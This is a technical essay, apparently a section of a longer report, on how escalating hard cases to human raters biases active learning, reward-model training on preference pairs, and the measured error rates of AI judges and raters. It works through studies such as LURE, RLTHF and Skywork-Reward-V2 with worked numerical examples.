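A pool of two cases shows why this works. The model's loss is 0.9 on the hard case and 0.1 on the easy one, so the true average is 0.5. People will label only one of the two. If the method picks the hard case 80% of the time, the unweighted loss averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which is too high. With one label from two cases, the LURE weight is 1/(2q), where q is the probability of picking the case that gets labeled. The estimate is 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625 when the method picks the hard case and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 when it picks the easy one. Over many repetitions, these estimates average 0.8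 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which matches the true average.

If the method picked the hard case 90% of the time, both estimates would be exactly 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the probability of selection is proportional to the loss. Nobody can select this way, because it requires knowing the losses before seeing the labels. But the result shows that favouring hard cases can make an estimate more precise if the weights are right.

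Like the 1/e(x) weights described earlier, the correction requires every unlabelled case to have some chance of selection, which a hard escalation threshold rules out for routine cases. If the method always picks the hard case, the estimate is always 0.45, because the easy case's loss is never counted. That is only 0.05 from the true average, but the error can be much larger. If the case that is never picked is a confident error, where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 2%, its loss is about 3.9 and the true average is 2.4, while the estimate is still 0.45.

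Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to meet the requirement. The developer can turn the model's uncertainty scores into probabilities, so that uncertain cases are more likely, but not guaranteed, to be picked. Or it can pick a case at random some of the time, say 10%, and use the ordinary selection method otherwise. In the pool of 1,000, the first case picked would then have a weight of about 0.1 if it was the method's own choice and about 9.1 if it was any other case. One random case would count about 90 times as much as one chosen by the method, so the estimate could change a lot depending on which random cases came up.

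### Why correction may not help neural networks

Farquhar and colleagues expected correcting the loss during training to produce better models. It did for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Active learning had picked too many unusual points, which pulled the line towards them. The correction moved it back close to the line that a fully labelled pool would have given.

For neural networks, the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss but did not improve the models. In the main test, a network with about 80,000 parameters learned to recognise handwritten digits. Networks trained with the weights did slightly worse on new images than those trained without them. Results were similar with pictures of clothing, a balanced set of digits, or a different way of estimating the network's uncertainty.

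Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. Active learning picks hard cases, so the average loss on the labelled cases is higher than on ordinary ones. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, because a flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones. Suppose the true loss is 0.50, selection adds 0.20 and overfitting subtracts 0.15. The training loss is then 0.55, which is close to the true loss. Correcting only the selection bias gives 0.35, which is much further off. Linear regression overfits very little, so little offsets its selection bias and the correction helps.

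Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with depth uncertainty networks, which should overfit less. These average the predictions of networks with different numbers of layers, and rely more on the shallower, simpler ones when they have little data. If the explanation is right, they should benefit from the correction much as linear regression did. On nine standard datasets, with 40 repetitions of each experiment, the weights again removed the bias from the estimated loss but had almost no effect on performance on new data.

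Murray and colleagues think the weights reduce bias but make training more erratic, because a few heavily weighted cases have a big influence. In their view, the gain and the loss roughly balance. They also dispute that the two biases can cancel, because they consider overfitting a form of variance, and variance always adds to a model's error. They suggest that linear regression gained from the weights because a simple model needs little data to fit well, so weighting adds hardly any variance.

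The test does not settle why correction fails. It depends on selection bias being larger than overfitting bias in these networks, and the paper contradicts itself on that point, with one passage describing overfitting bias as larger. In both papers, weighting repaired the estimated loss without producing better neural networks. The networks were tiny compared with a modern reward model, and neither paper tested preference data.

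Weighting matters less for flexible models, plausibly because a neural network can often fit a hard case and leave its answers to easy ones almost unchanged. A straight line can't move towards one unusual point without changing its predictions elsewhere, so its position depends on the balance between usual and unusual points. But flexibility doesn't make up for missing labels. If group B in the earlier example has none, a neural network may be able to fit that group and still not learn to, because nothing in its training data requires it.

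### Rare content and unlearnable questions

Some of the best evidence that training on selected cases can work comes from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's account of its early moderation classifier. OpenAI needed examples of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, most of which were very rare in what users sent. It labeled a mix of random text, text with a high score for at least one category, and text with a score close to 0.5.

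One experiment compared two classifiers, one trained on text chosen by active learning and the other on random text. Each started with 6,000 labelled public examples and gained about 2,000 examples of real traffic in each of three rounds. About 40% of the text chosen by active learning was undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random text. Threatening hate speech made up 0.67% of the chosen text and 0.03% of the random text, so a batch of 2,000 would contain, on average, about 13 examples if chosen by active learning and fewer than one if chosen at random.

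The classifier trained on selected text improved more in every category, and for some rare categories its performance rose as much as tenfold. Markov and colleagues measured this on about 5,500 samples of real traffic, so the gain was not limited to the kind of text they had selected. They did not test the three ways of choosing text separately, so the random part's contribution is unknown. However, the random part was the only way for people to see text that the classifier confidently cleared, whereas text that it confidently flagged reached them because of its high score.

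The performance measure depends only on how the classifier ranks texts, so it could hide a problem with the probabilities. Suppose a classifier learns from a set in which 40% of texts are undesired and then runs on traffic where the share is 3.4%. If the two sets differ only in that share, the classifier overstates the odds by a factor of

(0.40/0.60) / (0.034/0.966) ≈ 19

A text with a true probability of 10% would get a predicted probability of about 68%. The ranking would not change, but a company that escalates everything between 20% and 80% would send people many texts that it should have cleared. It would need to recalibrate the probabilities on ordinary traffic before using them in an escalation rule.

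Selection helped OpenAI because the classifier could learn from the selected examples. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found that models often couldn't do this when the task was answering questions about photographs, such as what sport someone is playing. They tested eight active learning methods with five models. Across four datasets, the methods did about as well as random selection, and sometimes worse.

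To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole labelled pool and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. Its confidence stayed low the whole time on 25% to 30% of the questions. The researchers read 100 of these questions from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into a few types. Some required reading text in the picture, knowing what a symbol meant, or reasoning in several steps. Others, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things, had no single answer.

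The active learning methods picked these questions early and turned to easier ones only when the hard ones began to run out. Random selection spread its labels over the whole pool, and the model learned more from them. When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly unlearnable questions, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less.

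The researchers needed the answers to the whole pool to find the unlearnable questions, so this was a diagnosis rather than a usable method. The models were also much weaker than current ones, which can read text in pictures. Fewer questions are unlearnable for a better model, but it still can't determine which object on the shelf the questioner meant. Ambiguous and faulty cases are common among escalated ones, as described earlier, so a company's most expensive labels may be the ones that improve its model least. Those labels may still be worth having if the cases need a decision.

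### When new labels retrain the selector

In most of these systems, the model that learns from the labels also chooses the next cases. It scores the new cases, people label the ones it selects, and the developer retrains it on their labels, which changes its scores and so its next selection. When the labels improve the model, it selects better cases for people to label. In the news task, the first few sports articles were enough for the model to recognise and select more of them.

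A model's confident error can persist through any number of rounds of labeling and retraining. If the model gives a kind of violation a 3% probability of breaking the rules, no one labels those cases, so retraining adds no new evidence to raise that probability. The error can get worse if the company also trains on the AI's own labels for routine cases, because those labels repeat it.

*On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) studies a system in which escalation and active learning are the same thing. A model monitors a structure such as a bridge and calls for an engineer when an inspection is worth more than it costs. The engineer's finding determines whether the structure is repaired and is also used to retrain the model.

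To illustrate such a rule with invented numbers, suppose a repair costs 100 and prevents a failure that would cost 1,000. If the model estimates an 8% chance of failure, doing nothing has an expected cost of 80, less than the repair. If the engineer could tell for certain whether the structure would fail, the owner would repair it only when necessary, at an expected cost of 8. The information is therefore worth 72, which justifies an inspection costing 30. If the model estimates a 0.5% chance of failure, the information is worth only 4.5, so nobody inspects and the model gets no label that could correct its estimate if it is wrong.

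Hughes and colleagues found that decisions improved at first but got worse later in learning, a decline they attribute to the biased sample. The model they started with learns what each state of the structure looks like and how common it is, and selective inspection distorts both. Models that learn only how to tell the states apart were much more robust, both on simulated data and on measurements from a real bridge, and could also reduce the number of inspections. A moderation classifier of that kind might therefore work better with labels from selected cases, although people would still need to see at least some examples of each type.

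### Fraud investigators and their alerts

Banks have run a similar loop for years. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a classifier ranks each day's card transactions by likelihood of fraud. Investigators phone the cardholders at the top of the list and label their recent transactions "genuine" or "fraudulent". The bank then uses these labels to update the classifier, typically at the end of the day.

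The investigators label the most suspicious transactions, while raters of escalated cases mostly label the most uncertain ones. Both sets of labels are unrepresentative. About 0.2% of transactions in the bank data were fraudulent, but fraud could make up most of what the investigators labelled if the alerts were accurate. A classifier trained only on their labels would learn to tell fraudulent from legitimate transactions among the suspicious ones, and might do badly on ordinary transactions.

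The bank has another source of labels. Cardholders report charges they did not make, and after a set period, such as a month, the bank counts every undisputed transaction as genuine. These labels cover nearly everything, including transactions that the classifier confidently passed. However, they come late, and fraudsters may have changed their methods by then. The bank also counts a fraud as genuine if the cardholder never notices it.

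Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two probabilities. In an earlier paper, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) found that keeping the labels separate could substantially raise the share of alerts that were real frauds, compared with pooling them. They attributed this to a faster reaction to new kinds of fraud, since the few recent labels were no longer outweighed by the many old ones. Weighting the transactions that investigators had labelled to make them more like ordinary transactions was not effective.

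Researchers disagree about whether always checking the most suspicious cases is a good way to learn. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reports that one study of card data found this rule was the best for learning and produced precise alerts. But in the insurance claim simulations in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), always investigating the most suspicious claims could leave a model with wrong estimates of what predicts fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated.

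Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims to investigate at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. A claim with a predicted probability of 30% would be ten times as likely to be investigated as one at 3%, but either could be chosen. In the simulations, the insurer appeared to find the right model using this rule. It didn't need to weight the claims, because Revelas and colleagues assumed that their model had the right form and that selection depended only on what the insurer had already seen. They prove that, under those assumptions, the insurer can update the model as if it had picked the claims at random. The remaining risk is that the insurer never collects the labels it needs.

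The findings may conflict because the studies measured different things. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that labelling and assessment coincide in this field, because a bank judges its system by how many of the top-ranked cards turn out to be fraudulent. A system can do well on that measure and still miss a whole type of fraud that it never ranks near the top. Revelas and colleagues measured whether the model learned the true pattern, including its rarely investigated parts, but they used simulated claims, and random investigations would reduce the amount of fraud a real insurer detects in the short run.

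Few companies that use AI judges have anything like the bank's delayed labels. Social media users can appeal deletions and report harmful posts that a moderation system let through, which gives moderators some information about routine cases. But when an AI judge confidently prefers the worse of two chatbot answers in a training set, no customer sees the verdict or has reason to dispute it. The company will find out only if it pays someone to review that pair.

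## What hard comparisons teach a reward model

A reward model learns from the differences between two answers. If both answers are equally good in some respect, the rater's choice gives no evidence of how much that respect matters. Escalated pairs are often close because the two answers are alike in the ways people care about most.

### A reward with two features

Suppose people judge answers by two things, and the true reward is

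r = 3 × correctness + 0.5 × style

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and style is 1 for a stylish answer and 0 for a plain one. An AI judge settles every pair in which only one answer is right. It sends human raters the pairs in which the answers are equally correct but only one is stylish. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater prefers the stylish answer with probability sigmoid(0.5), or about 62%.

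With enough of these labels, a developer can recover the style weight, which is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. The developer can't learn the correctness weight from them, because correctness adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. A weight of 3, 0 or −3 would fit the labels equally well.

In a routine pair where the correct answer is plain and the wrong one is stylish, the true gap is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so about 92% of people prefer the correct answer. A reward model with the right style weight and no correctness weight puts the gap at −0.5 and predicts that only 38% will. It ranks the wrong answer first, even though no model could better fit the human labels on hard pairs. Training a chatbot to raise this model's score rewards better style and does not penalize mistakes.

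A correctness weight of zero is a pessimistic assumption. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that already has some ability to recognize correct answers, and any correctness weight above 0.5 would rank the correct answer first in this pair. But the escalated labels don't prevent training from shifting the weight below 0.5.

Close pairs are still valuable. If the other weights are known, one label carries this much information about a feature's weight:

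p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

Here p is the probability that a rater picks the first answer, and p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when raters split evenly. It is about 0.235 for the escalated pair and 0.070 for the routine one, so a label on the escalated pair provides more than three times as much information about style. That label provides no information about correctness, because the two answers in the escalated pair are equally correct.

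Real escalated pairs are rarely this tidy. One answer might contain a small slip, worth 0.2 on the correctness scale, but be written just well enough to offset it. People would then split evenly, and each label would carry 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 units of information about correctness, a seventh of what the routine label carries. A reward model can learn about correctness from close pairs like this, but slowly.

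With 1,000 labels on style pairs, the developer can estimate the style weight with a standard error of about 0.065 but can't estimate the correctness weight. If 100 of those labels go to the routine pair instead, the developer can estimate the correctness weight of 3 with a standard error of about 0.38, and the standard error of the style weight rises only to 0.069.

The example so far assumes that raters make no mistakes, but people get a substantial share of escalated cases wrong. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the stylish answer wins about 57% of the time (0.8 × 0.622 + 0.2 × 0.378), and the learned style weight shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.30. A developer who knew the flip rate could correct for it, but would need nearly three times as many labels for the same precision.

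Majority voting distorts the weight in the other direction. If five raters vote on each style pair and the dataset keeps only the winner, the stylish answer wins about 72% of the pairs, and the learned weight rises to about 0.95. Keeping all five votes avoids this distortion.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each rater is from the pattern of agreement, then gives a pair less weight in training when reliable raters disagree about it. The weight can approach 1 for a unanimous vote and falls to 0.5 for an even split. This might change little on escalated data, because if most pairs are contested, most weights will be similar. The method also assumes that every pair has a true preference behind the votes, so it gives less weight to pairs on which raters disagree because they want different things.

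### Removing the hardest pairs

Much of the evidence on difficulty comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO compares the chatbot with a copy of itself from before training. The implicit reward of an answer is

β × ln(probability under the trained chatbot / probability under the copy)

where β is a constant. Training puts the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards through the same sigmoid that a reward model uses, so DPO results are relevant to reward models, although they may not carry over exactly.

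Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are too hard for a given model and that training on them makes it worse. To measure difficulty, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and recorded its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. A pair has a high validation loss when training on other pairs did not help the model predict its label.

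This measure seems to capture a stable property of each pair. Across 40 training runs with four models and different subsets of the data, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. For each model, a pair's average validation loss correlated at more than 0.92 with how late in training the model learned it.

The researchers then trained four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on two datasets. All four did better on both datasets when trained on only the easiest pairs, 50% of one dataset and 60% of the other. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred answers from each of two models to GPT-4-Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2. Both models were trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 pairs.

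| | All pairs | Easiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, adjusted for length | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The paper summarises the gain as 9% to 16%, meaning percentage points. Adjusting for length reduces the gain, because the new models tended to write longer answers, which AI judges often favour. The researchers also picked the 50% cut-off after seeing results on prompts from the same benchmark, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

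Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause, but performance still dropped when the researchers flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. This only rules out that most of those labels were wrong. If a third were wrong, flipping every label would correct that third and make the rest wrong. A better test was to flip only the labels that disagreed with a separate reward model, which raised the win rate by about half a point. Changing the learning rate did not help, nor did mixing random pairs in with the hard ones.

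Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. To support this, they trained Qwen models of three sizes on different shares of the smaller dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. The best result came from using the easiest 64% of pairs for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. If this trend continues, a much larger model could learn from nearly all the pairs.

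The printed examples suggest that bad labels also make some pairs hard. In one of the three hardest pairs, the question had three options and the rejected answer was "Yes." The preferred answer talked about the World Cup in the voice of an excited child and never named an option. The rejected answers in the three easiest pairs used a similar childish voice. The World Cup pair would therefore be hard for a model that had learned from most of the data to avoid that voice.

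The pairs in the middle of the difficulty range had correct labels and often involved arithmetic or translation, so removing hard pairs can make a model lose a skill. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after training on all the pairs, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60%, and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Part of the drop to 14.5% came from answers in the wrong format. The drop was smaller for the other three models.

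### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They used a chatbot already trained on preferences and an earlier copy of it to compute the implicit reward gap for every pair in a dataset, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

Their argument is about the size of the learning signal. During DPO, each pair's effect on the model is scaled by sigmoid(−β × gap), with the gap measured as in the paper. This factor is close to zero when the model already strongly prefers the right answer and one half when it has no preference, so a thousand pairs that the model already gets right with confidence would hardly change it.

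Chatbots trained with DPO on the hardest tenth of the data beat those trained on all of it in seven of eight results on AlpacaEval 2, across four datasets and two versions of the win rate. On UltraFeedback, the plain win rate was 19.5% with the hardest tenth and 16.8% with the full data. But training on a random tenth also gave a higher plain win rate than the full data on three of the four datasets, so some of the gain came from using less data, whatever its difficulty. The hardest tenth still beat a random tenth by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

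The study also trained ordinary reward models and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Training on the hardest tenth of the data gave a higher overall score than training on all of it for only one of the four datasets. The results are more informative for two parts of the benchmark, one with ordinary chat comparisons and the other covering reasoning, mainly mathematics and code.

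| Training data | Chat: hardest tenth | Chat: random tenth | Chat: all pairs | Reasoning: hardest tenth | Reasoning: random tenth | Reasoning: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.7% | 78.7% | 82.0% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 81.0% | 78.4% | 79.5% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 80.6% | 71.5% | 72.9% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

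The chat results are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the two-feature example. Reward models trained only on hard pairs still scored ordinary chat answers about as well as models trained on all the pairs, and sometimes better. They presumably kept much of what the underlying language model had already learned.

The reasoning results fit the example better. On all four datasets, reward models trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs were worse at recognising good reasoning than models trained on the full data, and on three of them they were also worse than models trained on a random tenth. The largest drop was on the Skywork data, mostly because there was less training data, since training on a random tenth caused almost as large a drop. On RLHFlow, the choice of pairs mattered more. The study didn't examine why, but one guess is that the selected pairs seldom contrasted a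 right solution with a wrong one.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) found a clearer advantage for hard cases in a different kind of training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, a model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks each final answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model learns from how far each attempt's score is above or below the group's average.

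Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average score is 0.25, so training reinforces the two right attempts with a signal of 0.75 each and discourages the other six with −0.25 each. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing.

The researchers measured difficulty by how often the untrained model solved each problem, then trained it on a tenth of them. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 34.2 points with the hardest tenth, 29.5 with a random tenth and 3.5 with the easiest. Attempts at the hardest problems gave mixed results, and so a usable signal, in 34% of training steps, compared with under 4% for the easiest. The paper's abstract mentions gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in its results is 40.3 points.

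Most of the difference is between training on easy problems and training on any others. On GSM8K, training on the hardest tenth of problems gave scores only 1 to 5 points higher than training on a random tenth, across four models. The advantage was 4 to 15 points on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects. On a much harder mathematics contest, only the model trained on hard problems improved on the original model, but the test had just 15 questions and it led by one.

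### Why the results conflict

GRPO is the easier case to explain. The program that checks the answers makes few mistakes, so hard problems are rarely mislabelled. Pikus and colleagues also measured how hard it is to answer a question, while the preference studies measured how hard it is to predict which of two finished answers a label favours. A very hard mathematics problem can still produce an easy comparison if one solution is right and the other is obviously wrong.

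The two DPO studies are harder to reconcile because their measures of difficulty are nearly the same. Validation loss is −ln sigmoid(β × gap), so for any single model, the pairs with the highest loss are the pairs with the smallest gap.

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, not by its distance from zero, so the pairs at the top are those on which the selecting model most strongly prefers the rejected answer. Their argument about the learning signal assumes that well-labelled pairs have gaps of zero or more, but they select any pairs with negative gaps first. The invented cases below show how each approach treats three kinds of pair.

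| Pair | Model's probability for the labelled choice | Loss | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Escalation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and the label agrees with the model | 95% | 0.05 | Keep | Drop | AI decides |
| Close | 50% | 0.69 | Depends on the other pairs | Depends on the other pairs | Person decides |
| Clear, but the label disagrees with the model | 5% | 3.00 | Drop | Keep | AI decides |

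The studies disagree most about the pairs in the bottom row, but an escalation rule would not send those pairs to humans, because the AI is confident about them. Both studies also needed the label to measure difficulty, whereas an escalation rule has to act before the pair is labelled. Neither study trained a model on the pairs with gaps closest to zero, positive or negative, which would most resemble escalated data.

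The two studies may have reached different results because they used different models to measure difficulty. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the other half of the same dataset, so a hard pair was one that conflicted with the rest of that dataset. The other study's model had learned its preferences from different data, so a pair could be hard for that model and still fit the dataset well, in which case it might teach something new. But both studies found that difficulty rankings were similar across models, which weakens this explanation.

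The amount of data differs too. The easiest half of a dataset still includes plenty of moderately difficult pairs that the easiest tenth leaves out. Qi and colleagues tested the rival method on a tenth of the data, and on UltraFeedback it did worse than choosing pairs at random. That result is weak evidence about keeping half. They also describe the method differently from its inventors, so they may not have reproduced it exactly.

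Even the study that favours hard pairs found some evidence that the very hardest ones are harmful. On SHP, a human-labelled dataset of 385,000 pairs, reward models trained on the hardest 10%, 15% or 20% all scored about 71% on RewardBench. Training on the hardest 5% lowered the score to 63%, well below the 69% for a random 10%. Too little data probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because that 5% is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the Skywork tenth that worked well. Wrong labels among the hardest pairs would explain it, but the study did not check the labels.

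The choice of test also matters. Removing hard pairs raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how much an AI judge likes the answers, but mathematics scores fell. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 reward models and found that gains on RewardBench above a score of about 80 did not reliably come with gains on seven newer benchmarks.

None of this explains why two studies got opposite results from nearly the same ranking of the pairs, even though both trained chatbots with DPO on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. The studies used different base models, AI judges, training settings and amounts of data. An experiment that ranked the pairs once and changed these factors one at a time could show why the results differed.

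### Human labels for hard pairs, AI labels for the rest

A company with an escalation rule would rarely train on human labels alone, because it also has the AI judge's labels for the routine pairs. If the judge gets those pairs right, the reward model should learn the correctness weight in the two-feature example from them. The question is how well the two kinds of label combine.

*RLTHF* reports the most striking result. An AI model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels all the pairs, and the developer trains a reward model on its labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the AI's own label and treats each part of the ranking differently:

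- It keeps the AI's labels where the reward model strongly agrees.
- It flips the AI's labels, without asking anyone, where the reward model most strongly disagrees.
- People label the pairs just above those, where the AI is still likely to be wrong.
- It leaves out a band of doubtful pairs in the middle.

The developer trains a new reward model on the result, usually counting each human label four times, and repeats the process for several rounds.

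On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), the reward model's accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the pairs. On a dataset of Reddit summaries (TL;DR), it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7%. The researchers then used these reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained chatbots on the relabelled data. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each chatbot's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

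| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels for randomly chosen pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

No person labelled anything for these experiments, though. When the method called for a human label, the researchers used one stored in the dataset. They had already trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of them on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as the correct answers throughout.

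The researchers altered the labels because both datasets contain many labelling mistakes, and chatbots trained on the altered labels did better than those trained on the originals, with win rates of 55.7% and 51.0% on HH-RLHF. But hard pairs are where raters make mistakes and where they honestly disagree. The experiment replaced many of their choices on such pairs with those of a reward model, which should be easier for another reward model to learn. The 6% to 7% figure therefore shows how few labels the method needs when each one is reliable and consistent, not that raters given only the hard pairs would supply such labels.

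A smaller experiment shows the risk of simply pooling human and AI labels. The researchers removed two features of the method, so that human labels counted only once and doubtful AI labels stayed in. After five rounds on HH-RLHF, accuracy had risen only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% when both features were in place. A few human labels made almost no difference among a larger number of AI labels that were often wrong.

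Liu and colleagues did use real raters, on a much larger scale. They started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, kept 26 million, and trained eight reward models on those. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs. They checked labels using search engines, AI assistants and detailed guidelines, and made the final decisions. After each round, the researchers looked for pairs similar to those their reward model had got wrong. Several AI models then labelled these pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. In the second stage, a pair could keep its existing label if the reward model gave that label a probability above 0.5, and AI models reviewed the rest.

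In a test on the first round of the first stage, having AI models check the data without human examples raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3 points. In a separate comparison, raters with the full set of tools and guidelines raised the score by 3.2 points, but those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4.

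The researchers also flipped the labels in the 14 million pairs they had discarded and added those pairs to the training data, which raised the largest model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Flipping had done little in the study by Gao and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that these researchers flipped labels that AI models guided by human examples had judged wrong, rather than every label on a hard pair.

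### How confident errors enter the reward model

Both methods look for mistakes by checking for disagreement, which works well when an AI judge's mistakes are scattered. If the judge usually prefers accurate summaries but once picks an inaccurate one, a reward model trained on all its labels will tend to disagree with that label.

A consistent mistake leaves no such trace. Suppose the judge always prefers a long answer with a factual error to a short correct one. The reward model learns this preference from the judge's labels, so it agrees with them. *RLTHF* would place these pairs in the part of the ranking where it keeps the AI's labels. People check a sample from that part, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 of the 161,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. Checking it would reveal a judge that had misunderstood the whole task, but a sample of 160 would have a 73% chance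 of missing a mistake that affected one pair in 500.

The second stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2* has a similar weakness. If the existing label came from an AI model that favors long answers, and the reward model favors them too, the two agree and the pair passes. The researchers added a partly independent check, a reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified. How much this check helps depends on which pairs people verified. If they verified only escalated pairs, its training data would include no human labels for long, wrong answers that the judge confidently preferred.

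The running example shows how much the pattern of mistakes matters. Suppose its 10,000 cases are preference pairs. The AI then mislabels 340 of the 8,500 routine pairs. If these mistakes are spread evenly, 4% of the labels for each kind of pair are wrong. When people would always choose the better answer, the reward model learns that it wins about 96% of the time, which is a minor distortion.

But if all 340 errors fall among 500 pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the AI labels 68% of those pairs wrongly, and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer. The 1,500 human labels can't directly correct this if they include no such pairs.

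Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that adding a small number of human labels to a large number of AI labels does not generally remove the AI's bias and may even reinforce it. They propose measuring the bias and subtracting it. The AI labels the pairs that people have labelled as well, and training minimises

corrected loss = average loss on AI labels − average of w × (loss with the AI's label − loss with the human label)

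The second average covers only the pairs with human labels. The weight w corrects for differences in how the answers were written, for example if one chatbot wrote the answers that people labelled and another wrote the rest.

Suppose w is 1 for every pair and the average loss on the AI-labelled data is 0.30. On the pairs that people labelled, the loss is 0.35 with the AI's labels and 0.45 with the human ones. The AI's labels understate the loss by 0.10, so the corrected loss is 0.40. Training repeats this calculation as the model changes, which steers the model towards what people prefer. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, models trained this way did nearly as well as models trained on reliable labels for every pair, although for some tasks another model replaced the human raters.

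The correction assumes that prompts with human labels come from the same distribution as those without, and an escalation rule breaks this assumption. In the running example, the AI is wrong on 40% of the escalated cases and 4% of the routine ones. A developer who applied the error rate from the escalated cases to everything would overstate the rate on routine cases tenfold. The correction could also be in the wrong direction, because the AI's mistakes on close pairs may be unrelated to its mistakes on pairs where it is confident. As with LURE, weights can't fix this when no routine pair has a human label.

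Further training can then make the mistake more common. If the reward model scores long, wrong answers above short, correct ones, a chatbot trained on its scores will write more of the long, wrong ones. If the company evaluates the new chatbot with the same AI judge, the judge will confidently prefer those answers, so the escalation rule will not send them to a person.

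## How selected labels distort error rates and human baselines

Companies also use human labels to measure how often their AI systems and raters are wrong. In the running example, an AI decides 8,500 of 10,000 cases and people decide the other 1,500. If the company had a correct reference label for every case, it would find these error rates.

| Who decides | Routine cases | Escalated cases | All cases |
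|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4% | 40% | 9.4% |
| People alone | 6% | 25% | 8.85% |
| AI and people under the escalation rule | 4% | 25% | 7.15% |

In practice the company has reference labels only for the escalated cases, so it sees only part of this table. On those cases, the AI would have been wrong 40% of the time, more than four times its 9.4% error rate on the full set. People's logged error rate is 25%, nearly three times the 8.85% they would have on the full set.

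The most misleading comparison is between the AI's 4% error rate on the cases it kept and people's 25% on the cases they received. (The company may know the 4% from the labels it collected to set the threshold.) This comparison makes people look six times as error-prone as the AI, although they would make slightly fewer mistakes on the full set. A manager who therefore let the AI decide everything would increase total errors. A manager who looked only at the 40% and dropped the AI would also increase them.

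These rates can also change while everyone's accuracy on each case stays the same. Suppose a new version of the AI handles the 500 easiest of the 1,500 escalated cases itself, and people had made 50 of their 375 mistakes on those 500. People now make 325 mistakes on the remaining 1,000 cases, so their logged error rate rises from 25% to 32.5%, even though they answer those cases the same way as before.

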